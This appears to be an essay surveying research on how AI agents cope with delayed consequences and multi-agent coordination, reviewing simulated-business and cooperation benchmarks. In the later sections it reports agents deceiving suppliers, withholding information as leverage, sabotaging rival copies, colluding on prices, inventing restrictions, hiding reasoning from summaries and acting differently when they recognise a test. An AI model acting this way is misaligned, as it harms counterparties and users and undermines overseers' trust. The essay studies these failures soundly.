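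When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the true answer to step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. A reliable check halfway through may therefore both catch errors and let the agent start again with less to keep track of. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, so agents doing real-world work may behave differently. But the restart required a verified answer at the midpoint, which a task with late feedback often cannot provide.

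### Four attempts a year

An agent that makes attempts one after another can make 17,520 in a year if each result arrives 30 minutes after the attempt starts, but only four if each result takes 90 days.

Suppose the agent is comparing two strategies, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 60%. It needs roughly 400 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The 800 attempts take 17 days if feedback arrives in half an hour, but almost 200 years if it takes 90 days.

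Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty because it works in rounds, and the results of each round change the model that makes the next attempts. If each round takes 90 days, developers can correct the model's behaviour only four times a year, however fast their computers are.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates how little information a model gets from each attempt at a task. A pass or fail gives at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, the average is about 0.08 bits. In late pretraining, by contrast, a model may get about three bits from each token (a word or part of a word). A model practising tasks that take a person an hour and a half might produce a million tokens before it gets its one bit, and on month-long projects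 it would get one bit a month.

This limit applies to the information available and does not measure how much models learn from it. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of the text in pretraining is of little value. Scoring partial success can also provide more than one bit, though according to the essay, a model probably could not extract more than a few useful ones. Reinforcement learning has still produced models that solve olympiad mathematics problems and do demanding software work, though computers can check many of those answers quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, describes the data on scaling up reinforcement learning as thin, so it is uncertain how much the limit will matter.

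Parallel trials can partly make up for slow feedback. If developers could run all 800 attempts at once, they would compare the two strategies in 90 days instead of two centuries. But ten improvements, each based on the results of the last, would still take two and a half years. The attempts also need separate surroundings. A company can run 800 copies of a computer system fairly cheaply, but it cannot open 800 restaurants on the same street to compare menus. A simulator would avoid both problems if it reproduced whatever determines the real outcome.

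Developers can also use a proxy signal, an early measurement that usually goes with later success. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training an agent to operate ordinary software. A program provides the reward when it can check the outcome, as in a game. For more open-ended tasks, the model itself scores the attempt from the full text record and the last five screenshots. The score arrives immediately, but the screenshots cannot show, for example, whether goods the agent ordered will arrive next month.

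A proxy can also reward the wrong thing. A restaurant that judged its progress by bookings could fill every table by selling meals below cost. Minsky similarly worried that if machines learned to reward themselves when they saw signs associated with success, their values could drift harmfully.

Even quick, automatic checks take work to build. *UI-Mate* (2026), another project on agents that use software, generates its practice tasks by machine because writing them by hand is expensive. Each task has a checking program that must return 0 in the starting state and 1 in a completed state. A further stage tests whether the program matches the instruction, since a faulty program could meet both conditions and still reward the wrong result.

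### How feedback could affect the order of automation

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, provide an economic model of what happens when some tasks are easier to learn from than others. AI improves at a task as data about it accumulate, and firms automate the task once AI can do it more cheaply than people. The productivity of AI on task $i$ is

$$\psi_i = f_i A_i^{\eta},$$

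where $A_i$ is the amount of useful data and $\eta$, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the returns to more data diminish. The factor $f_i$ measures how well the task turns data into productivity. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that it may be low for long procedures with sparse rewards. They also suggest that tasks with easily verified results may accumulate data faster, which has the same effect in the model as a higher $f_i$.

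More data can make up for a low $f_i$, but it may take a lot. A task with half the $f_i$ of another needs $2^{1/\eta}$ times as much data to reach the same productivity. With an $\eta$ of 0.2, the value in the paper's illustrations, that is 32 times as much.

The data come from doing the task itself and from related tasks. If every task can benefit from every other through a short enough chain of related tasks, the model predicts that AI eventually takes over nearly all of them, including those with a low $f_i$. Without these links, the outcome depends partly on how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. If substitution is difficult, AI still eventually takes over nearly all tasks, but more and more slowly unless capital grows. With an $\eta$ of 0.2, the share of tasks left to people eventually halves only each time the economy's age multiplies by sixteen.

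Poor feedback therefore delays automation in this model but does not necessarily prevent it. Farboodi and colleagues do not measure $f_i$ for any real task, and they treat verifiability and reward density only as possible interpretations of it. The model is also about cost, and an attacker might use an agent that no ordinary firm would consider worth the price. If the model applies to dangerous work at all, most of the useful data would probably come from related legitimate tasks, because few people do the dangerous ones.

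In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly expect AI to take over any work that metrics can capture, including much that people now consider creative. That would put the boundary at what people can measure, but measurable results do not always come quickly. For example, a firm can measure its annual profit exactly, but only once a year.

### Planning with separate information

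Other parties can make a task harder even when the planner already knows every rule, probability and reward. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such planning problems by how quickly the work of finding a good enough plan grows with the size of the problem. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013 online copy; journal version 2002) compared three cases. In each, the task is to determine whether any plan can achieve a given average reward within a fixed number of steps.

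| Who acts | Complexity | What this means in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole situation | P-complete | The work grows polynomially, so doubling the problem multiplies the work by a limited factor |
| One agent that sees part of the situation | PSPACE-complete | There is probably no polynomial method, and exact methods take exponential time |
| Two or more agents that each see different parts | NEXP-complete | There is certainly no polynomial method, and exact methods most likely take doubly exponential time |

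"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. Exponential work can double each time the problem grows by one unit, and doubly exponential work grows far faster.

Late feedback can turn the first case into the second, because a result that has not arrived is a hidden part of the situation. An agent acting alone can deal with hidden facts by planning from a belief state, which is a list of how likely each possible situation is given everything the agent has seen. Two agents that see different things have no common list, because neither knows exactly what the other has seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning, identifies this as the reason for the second jump in difficulty.

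Bernstein and colleagues used a puzzle about tiling an enormous floor to prove the result for two agents. Each agent learns one position on the floor, but not its partner's, and chooses a tile for its own position. The agents avoid a penalty if their two tiles could both belong to a valid pattern. To be sure of avoiding the penalty whatever positions they get, they must agree beforehand on a valid pattern for the whole floor. The floor can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle, so even writing out the pattern could take exponential time.

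The agents in the puzzle cannot talk after they learn their positions. If they could instantly and effortlessly share everything they saw, they could plan as one agent, as in the second case. Copies of one AI model that work for the same user might come fairly close to this. A florist and a caterer would not, because they have other customers and may prefer to keep some facts private.

Bernstein and colleagues also assume that all the agents want the same thing. When goals differ, a planner can look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party could do better by changing only its own. Finding one is PPAD-complete even in a two-player game with a table of payoffs, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The problem becomes easier if a mediator can privately recommend an action to each player. For games like these, a computer can then find, in polynomial time,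 recommendations that no player gains by ignoring. A coordinator whom all the parties trust may therefore make planning much easier, but an AI agent would first have to earn that trust.

These results describe how quickly difficulty grows with size in the hardest cases, so they don't show how hard a real task is. A wedding with twenty suppliers may be much easier than the hardest case of its size. The results also concern methods that always correctly determine whether a plan can reach the target, while most people are content with a plan that works reasonably well. Above all, the results apply to people as much as to AI. Human planners organise weddings without solving the general problem. They have the suppliers do most of their work separately, leave spare time in the schedule and phone the florist again the week before.

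## How do agents perform when consequences arrive weeks later?

If delayed feedback makes work harder for agents, they should do worse when their mistakes take weeks to show. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* with SMB Bench, a simulation in which an agent does the buying for a produce wholesaler for 90 days. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers that order regularly.

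Each morning the agent starts a new conversation and remembers only what it has written in its notebook. It can search the business's records, compare suppliers' prices, place orders and update its notes before it ends the day. It can also switch on emergency cover for a restaurant. The wholesaler then buys anything missing from that restaurant's order on the local market, at about two and a half times the normal price.

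Mistakes in this business are easy to overlook. When the broccoli runs out, the records show how much shoppers bought but not how much more they wanted. A restaurant that receives too little may order less over the following weeks, and the wholesaler can lose two-thirds of that restaurant's orders after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short. Emergency cover keeps restaurants happy but uses cash that the agent needs for new stock.

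Bansal and colleagues ran each of six businesses under three conditions. In a normal quarter, restaurants keep ordering as usual after a short delivery. In a customer-loss quarter, they order less after one. In a supplier-shock quarter, they also order less, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from Day 21. The agent sees the same information on the first day in all three, so it can only learn which condition it faces from later events. Its score is the change in the value of the business, minus a penalty for customers it has driven away.

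Three scripted buyers provide a comparison. The fixed buying rule estimates demand from the last 14 days, corrects for products that ran out, and orders that amount plus a small buffer from the cheapest supplier. It earned an average of $6,412 per quarter. The scripted expert follows wholesalers' own practices, such as combining orders to save delivery fees and covering every restaurant from the first day, and averaged $10,795. The third buyer replans daily with the future known in advance, and averaged $16,923.

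Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models in 859 valid runs. Only three models beat the fixed buying rule on average, and none did so in every run.

| Buyer | All quarters | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$7,749 | +$10,145 | +$6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$7,703 | +$9,346 | +$6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$7,275 | +$12,545 | +$4,640 |
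| Fixed buying rule | +$6,412 | +$10,051 | +$4,592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +$5,404 | +$10,331 | +$2,941 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +$907 | +$9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | +$7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest) | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched the fixed rule in normal quarters but fell almost $8,000 behind it in the others. The delayed losses therefore hurt Opus's results much more than the rule's, even though the rule does not respond to them.

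However, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon did better relative to the rule in the harder, customer-loss quarters than in the normal ones. By Day 14 of those harder quarters, Carbon had emergency cover for everything the restaurants ordered, and Astra had it for 94%. Carbon also had full cover in normal quarters, so it was probably taking a precaution from the start, which meant it didn't have to learn from lost orders.

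### Diagnosis without action

Most models ordered too little stock, often less than their own notes called for. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models in detail and found 136 cases where an agent wrote down a demand forecast. In 107 of them, the agent stocked less than 60% of the forecast. In one run, GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days and planned a modest increase, but it kept ordering too little, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

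Agents were slower still to respond to lost customers. The nine models completed 323 quarters in which restaurants reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of these (21.4%), the agent correctly wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It also extended cover to all six customers within three days in only 12 of those 69 (3.7% of all quarters). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs and never acted on it within three days. On Day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the fall in orders on outside demand, and it did not switch on cover until Day 71.

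Agents may have managed more than 3.7% of the quarters well, because an agent that covered every restaurant from the first day had no lost orders to explain and so could not count as a success on this measure. Agents may also have noticed the problem without writing it down. For 91 stocking decisions, two OpenAI models wrote the reason for holding back an order in their notebooks, but it never appeared in the published summaries of their reasoning.

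Bansal and colleagues tested whether the agents' plans would have worked, using a simulator that can restore the business as it stood on any morning and rerun it with the same random events. They took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after a week with frequent shortages, that it should stock more. The models had raised their orders in only eight of those cases. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the planned orders, the result for the quarter improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, a large gain for a business with a typical profit margin of about 3%.

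This is good evidence that failing to act cost the agents money, at least inside the simulator. But the replay covered only restocking. Emergency cover is a harder decision because it is expensive and brings much less benefit in a normal quarter. An agent unsure which kind of quarter it faces has some reason to hesitate.

The normal quarters also help to separate learning from habit. Between Day 14 and Day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 extended its emergency cover by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 26 points in normal quarters, so the increase in customer-loss quarters isn't good evidence of learning. None of the nine models showed a reliably larger increase when restaurants were reacting than in normal quarters.

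Individual runs sometimes did much better. One Gemini 4 Argon agent covered two restaurants on Day 2 and left four uncovered. By Day 10, those four had roughly halved their orders while the other two had not, and the agent covered the four that morning. The cause was easy to identify because the two groups differed mainly in whether they had received full deliveries.

### Training an agent on recorded mornings

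Bansal and colleagues also tried to train a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to handle delayed effects, after two simpler methods had failed. The first rewarded a model for single restocking decisions, which improved those decisions but lowered its profit over the whole quarter, because products share trucks, storage and cash. The second trained an earlier Qwen model to copy the recorded actions of 44 profitable runs, but the model broke down in 17 of 24 trials and never beat the run it was continuing.

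The third method started from recorded runs by stronger models. The simulator restored a business as it stood on a morning between Day 60 and Day 85, and Qwen ran the rest of the quarter four times. Each attempt earned a reward if it made more profit than the original run. All four attempts shared the same history and the same random events afterward, so the differences in profit came from Qwen's decisions. Starting late in the quarter also cut the wait for a result to between 5 and 30 simulated days. The training used only 64 attempts and cost about $606.

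The final test used a business that was not used in training. The trained model lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained one. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect of training could plausibly be anywhere from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better per quarter.

The change in behaviour was clearer. The trained model switched off emergency cover about once per quarter instead of about six times, and it lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters instead of three. It still recognised the effects of empty shelves roughly 85% of the time, about as often as before. Training seems to have made the model better at sticking to a decision, but not at diagnosing the problem.

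The trained model then stuck to emergency cover, which exposed its failure to keep enough stock through its other buying. It spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. For about 90% of its emergency spending, the trained model had passed up a normal supplier's offer that it could have bought on credit. In five of the 12 quarters, it ran out of money for emergency cover at some point.

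Written instructions may have helped more than training did. The researchers gave both the trained and untrained versions of the model rules drawn from the records of other businesses, including one to cover every restaurant from the first day. On the business used to develop these instructions, the untrained model went from an average loss of $8,599 to an average profit of $1,216, partly because fewer runs broke down. Training added about $1,200 there, well within the margin of error.

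A lack of knowledge was probably a large part of the problem for this small model. But more advice did not always help. An intermediate version of the instructions increased the average loss to $15,188, mainly because the model often wrote responses so long that it hit its output limit, which ended the run.

### Four other simulated businesses

Several other research groups have built simulated businesses to test agents over long periods. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a subscription software company for 500 simulated days. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), they run a start-up that takes on contracts for a simulated year. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop that sells abroad, with a year's festivals compressed into 30 trading days. In *Vending-Bench 2*, built by the agent-testing company Andon Labs, an agent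 runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's description of the test.

| Benchmark | Starting money | Best AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best of three runs) | $15.8 million from a fixed rule |
| YC-Bench | $200,000 | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6, average) | A simple rule that always takes the best-paid contract |
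| Business Arena | $80,000 | $188,488 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, average) | $436,195 from an expert-designed strategy |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra, average) | About $63,000, estimated for a strong human strategy |

The comparisons are not equally fair. Chen and colleagues searched through many versions of their fixed rule in the simulator and reported the best one, while each agent had to manage a company it had never seen. The $63,000 figure for Vending-Bench 2 was calculated rather than achieved by a person. Newer models have since overtaken those tested on the first three benchmarks.

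Even so, the best agents in three of the four benchmarks did worse than a strategy that people had designed or estimated, and many agents did far worse. In CEO-Bench, only three of 16 models ended their best run with more than the $1 million they started with. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two. In Business Arena, 51% of runs lost money.

Agents also fail to act on their own correct diagnoses outside SMB Bench. In YC-Bench, about a third of clients are traps. Once an agent accepts a contract from one, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. Agents see only their 20 most recent turns, so they have to write down which clients to avoid, but in about two-thirds of runs they kept no such list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time and then accepted four tasks in the next turn. Grok 4.20 correctly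 noted that it was running out of money, but still took a contract from a client whose jobs had always failed. In Business Arena, MiniMax M2.5 recognised that delivery costs differed by country, but in one run it charged the same price everywhere and sold 98 of its 142 orders below cost.

Other failures have little to do with delay. Some agents in Business Arena left most of their money unused, and others filled their shops with goods that didn't sell. MiniMax M2.5 made an average of about 23 sales without the required permits and paid $51,750 in fines. Each illegal sale carried its own fine, so late feedback probably doesn't explain the repeated violations.

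Vending-Bench 2 mainly tests whether an agent can keep working sensibly for a long time. He et al. point out that the effects of a bad price in Vending-Bench show up in the next day's sales. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling or changing suppliers. The gap between $15,515 and $63,000 may therefore reflect poor bargaining and analysis more than trouble with delayed results. The best score has risen by roughly $800 a month.

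A model can do well in one simulated business and badly in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of 15 models in Business Arena but went bankrupt in two of its three YC-Bench runs, where it never used the notebook. A single ability to cope with late consequences can't easily explain both results. Performance also depends on the software around the model. When Chen and colleagues ran the same models in the standard coding tools Claude Code and Codex, the agents took far fewer actions and earned less.

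### Separating delay from other difficulties

All five benchmarks combine delay with hidden information, limited cash and an unfamiliar business. CEO-Bench partly tests whether the long horizon causes the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation from 500 days to 50, every model they tested still finished with less money than it started with. They take this as a sign that agents also struggle to coordinate decisions over a short period. But a company that starts with no customers may need more than 50 days to earn back what it spends on finding them, so the shorter test does not remove the problem of delay. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that a changing market was a large part of the difficulty.

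Business Arena lets researchers restore a saved business and try a different decision from the same point. Pan and colleagues also compared scripted strategies that used or ignored features of the market. For example, choosing products according to evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two careless strategies. These comparisons show that the simulation rewards sensible business decisions, but they don't measure how much of an agent's failure comes from delay.

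SMB Bench isolates delay best because its normal and customer-loss quarters have the same business, starting information and rules, except for how restaurants react. The supplier-shock quarters isolate it less well because they also change the market partway through.

Even the customer-loss comparison does not isolate the effect of delay, because short deliveries cause a delayed loss of customers in one condition and no loss in the other. In a stricter experiment, which Bansal and colleagues did not run, restaurants would cut their orders by the same amount in both conditions, but the next morning in one and three weeks later in the other. If agents responded well to the immediate cut and badly to the late one, delay itself would be the likely cause. Many of the failures the researchers recorded also came after the agent had worked out what was wrong, when the delay no longer kept it from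 seeing the problem.

They chose the tasks by screening 42 candidates and keeping delayed effects that would noticeably harm most businesses if the buyer ignored them. This makes sense for a test of delayed consequences, but the scores therefore do not measure how often such effects cause trouble in ordinary work.

The other parties in these simulations are programs, and they may tolerate behaviour that real businesses or people would not. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices when bargaining, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier might stop trading with such a customer or sue, so a simulation without these risks could make deception look more profitable than it is.

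Agents may also behave differently because they recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2, which came third in SMB Bench, placed twelfth in Vending-Bench 2. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says that the model remembered the paper describing the test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and bargained weakly. The suspicion may have caused some of this caution, but the article does not establish this.

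SMB Bench and YC-Bench also come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, Oro AI and Collinear AI respectively. Companies that sell agent training benefit when tests show that existing agents need more of it. But the main pattern does not depend on these two benchmarks. CEO-Bench, from a team at Princeton University, also found that no agent could beat a fixed rule. Bansal and colleagues published their runs and reported their own failed training methods, which makes their work easier to check.

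Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids the doubts about simulated customers by having AI models think of business ideas and try to make a profit from them in the real world. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. People's new businesses often lose money at first too, so these figures are weak evidence that AI is worse at starting one. It is also hard to tell from them how well agents handle delay, since a business with no sales may just be selling something nobody wants.

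## How do agents perform when several parties must act together?

In SMB Bench, the agent makes every decision itself and its customers only react. Other work succeeds only if several parties each do their share. Those parties can be copies of one model working for the same user, such as ten copies of Claude working on one program for a programmer. They can be different agents with a shared goal, such as two companies' agents that jointly run a website. Or they can be people or agents with their own aims, like the florist who takes a better-paid job.

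Copies of an agent can share everything they know, and nobody has to persuade them. Different agents may want the same result but interpret the same signal differently. Parties with their own aims can also refuse, withhold information or ask for something in return. In the worst case, planning is far harder when each party has different information than when one agent plans alone, but there is fairly little evidence on how agents perform in practice. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures, and only two focused mainly on coordination.

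### Two copies with half the facts each

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much worse a model does when two copies each hold half of a problem than when one copy holds all of it:

$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 as a pair has a tax of 0.3, a third of its solo score.

Sun and colleagues ran 11 models 50 times each on 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent could solve fairly easily, such as finding a path across a grid. In the paired version, two copies of a model each got half of the puzzle, and neither half was enough to solve it. The copies could exchange up to 50 messages. The agent working alone could revise its answer, so that the pair would not benefit just from having more turns. The weakest models succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone. The gap shrank steadily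 as models became more capable, but even the strongest did worse in pairs.

The conversations failed at four stages. Suppose each agent has half of a street map and they need a route across town. One agent may make up a street that is on neither half (a failure of grounding). The agents may never ask each other whether a bridge is open (querying), or they may pick a route before combining the two halves (integration). One agent may also accept the other's route without tracing it (re-derivation). Most failed conversations went wrong at more than one stage.

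Adding four instructions to the prompt, one for each stage, recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). Much of the loss therefore came from behavior that a few sentences could correct. A stronger partner also helped. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 on average and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35, but a mixed pair scored about 0.73, well above the midpoint.

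Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, two of the strongest models in the study, are now more than a year old. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports results for newer models. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. This also suggests that the loss shrinks as models become more capable, but most of the improvement came from one model.

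### Ten copies that could help for free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found no such steady improvement. In their game, ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of them initially held by other agents. A public list shows who has what. Agents can request information without penalty, and they keep any information they send. Each agent's instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple script that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished tasks at once completes about 204 tasks.

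Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as the script, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65% as many. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the script's total, so it knew how to ask for information and submit tasks. It reached 15% when a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them. About 39% of o3's private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The game had no trading, but one of o3's notes called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information sent almost tripled o3's output.

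The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Automating the requests cut its result from 50% to 17%, even though it had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. It may have struggled with the number of automatic requests. If so, this version of the game doesn't cleanly measure willingness to help. All eight models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

### Agents without a shared convention

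Copies of one model may have similar habits. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work together without first agreeing on a method. In one game, Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess whether it is a cat or a dog. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, but nobody has told the players what the light means. She can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. If Bob has to guess what the light means, the pair earns 0 on average.

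Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, treated "on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated it as the natural signal for a dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. The share of cases in which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. In the rest, it switched on the light for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information.

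Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Giving the models a short written principle against relying on arbitrary conventions led them to choose the safe option consistently. But in other games, the same principle made agents too cautious to develop a convention during play.

The three tests measure different things, which could explain why capability helps in one and not reliably in the others.

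| Test | What success requires | Newest models | Effect of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split puzzles | Asking for facts, combining them and checking the answer | Mostly 2025, one from 2026 | Losses shrink |
| Free exchange of information | Helping others without personal gain | 2025 | No clear link |
| Cat & Dog | Noticing that a signal has no agreed meaning | 2026 | Mixed |

In the split puzzles, both agents share one answer and one score, so neither can benefit from holding information back. Yadav and colleagues' game also records each agent's own revenue, and o3 seems to have treated this as a competition. The correlation between capability and performance was 0.16, but with only eight models, the true correlation could be anything from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive. Agents could solve Cat & Dog by agreeing on a plan in a single message beforehand, so the game matters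 mainly for agents that meet without a chance to talk, such as two self-driving cars at a narrow tunnel.

### Handing work over and acting at the same moment

Timing also matters in joint work. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, placed teams of three agents in a survival game where they explore, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks involve a handover, in which one agent starts mining a rock and another must finish within a set time. Others require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step.

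Agents found handovers easier than simultaneous action. On tasks that rewarded only simultaneous action, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, collected 18% of the available reward, and the next-best models collected 9%. These tasks also require agents to find each other and stand in the right places, so timing is not the only difficulty. In ordinary software, agreeing on what to do and getting everyone ready is usually harder than acting at the same moment. A scheduled program, for example, can send twenty emails in the same second.

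Agents that were better at ordinary tasks were not always better at coordinating. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned about twice as much reward for ordinary tasks as Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, but less than half as much for coordination. When Tessera and colleagues stopped agents from sending messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% of the maximum, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Mixed teams of different models scored an average of 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models did when teamed with copies of themselves, although most mixed teams did slightly better at ordinary tasks. The researchers tested only six mixed teams.

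A team of three people scored 18.9% for coordination on the hardest setting, barely more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the team played only 455 of a possible 10,000 steps before its two hours ran out. The comparison is also rough because the players were three of the paper's authors and played a single session.

### Tasks that need other people's consent

In all these games, the parties at least officially share a goal. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as personal assistants that often need a reply, permission or a decision from someone else. Each of its eight simulated worlds lasts 60 days and contains 24 problems that the agent must discover for itself. For example, an insurer may report an unpaid premium even though the bank has a receipt for it. The agent succeeds only if it resolves the problem or keeps the user's options open before a deadline.

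GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 61.6% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 36.1%. Grok 4.6 came last with 23.6%. Astra ran in different software from the other five models, which may have affected its lead.

About half of the failures occurred even though the agent had obtained all the key facts in time. Agents often invented restrictions or failed to follow up when a contact became available again. In one run, an office rejected a rent-review request because the evidence did not fit the procedure. Qwen3.8 Max guessed that another record was missing and waited for it, although nobody had asked for one.

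Tasks that depended on someone's preference, permission or agreement were especially likely to fail late. Among the five models that used the same software, these tasks made up 18% of the total but 61% of the cases where the agent took a suitable step but the problem remained. In one task, a hardship letter paused a mortgage payment, but the bank still planned to collect it. DeepSeek succeeded when it asked the responsible office to apply the pause. In another run, it consulted the same parties but treated the letter as final and proposed to stop the payment itself, which did not resolve the conflict.

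A task that depends on another party is not always hard. When an agent noticed in time that an expected event had not happened, it usually only had to ask the responsible institution, and it succeeded 91% of the time. Agents also did well when a reply told them exactly what to correct. They followed up all 99 requests that came back with such instructions in time to act, and 91 succeeded. Clear feedback from the other party seems to remove much of the difficulty.

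### Bargaining and conflict

A counterparty may also want the opposite of what the agent wants. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests this with an agent that buys a product from another agent. If the buyer would pay at most $b$, the seller would accept at least $s$, and they agree on a price $p$ in between, the buyer's share of the available gain is

$$\frac{b - p}{b - s}.$$

A buyer who would pay up to \$100 for something the seller would sell for \$60 captures only 5% of the gain by paying \$98. The four models tested nearly always closed the deal, but on average they captured close to 0% of the gain. GPT-4.1 usually bargained carelessly. The newer GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly followed a sensible procedure but still got bad prices. In a second test, agents scheduled meetings with someone who preferred the opposite times. They did better but still ended up below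 the midpoint on average. Explicit advice to fight for the user's interests helped but did not close the gap.

But the seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the buyers. It captured almost nothing as a buyer and almost everything as a seller, so these models don't simply lack the ability to bargain. The seller always made the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit, which may have pulled the final price up. An agent can also bargain badly and still succeed at its task, if getting the goods matters more than saving money and it has enough money to pay the higher price.

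Even copies of one model can become opponents if they have different instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon sabotaged each other's work, for instance by disabling accounts and repeatedly shutting down rival programs. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of those truces came only after one copy had locked the others out.

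Rival agents can also coordinate very well when the same arrangement benefits all of them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by using a public list, where each could immediately see what the others charged.

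### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest success by a team of agents seems to contradict the idea that coordination holds agents back. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. This solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, running on an internal model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

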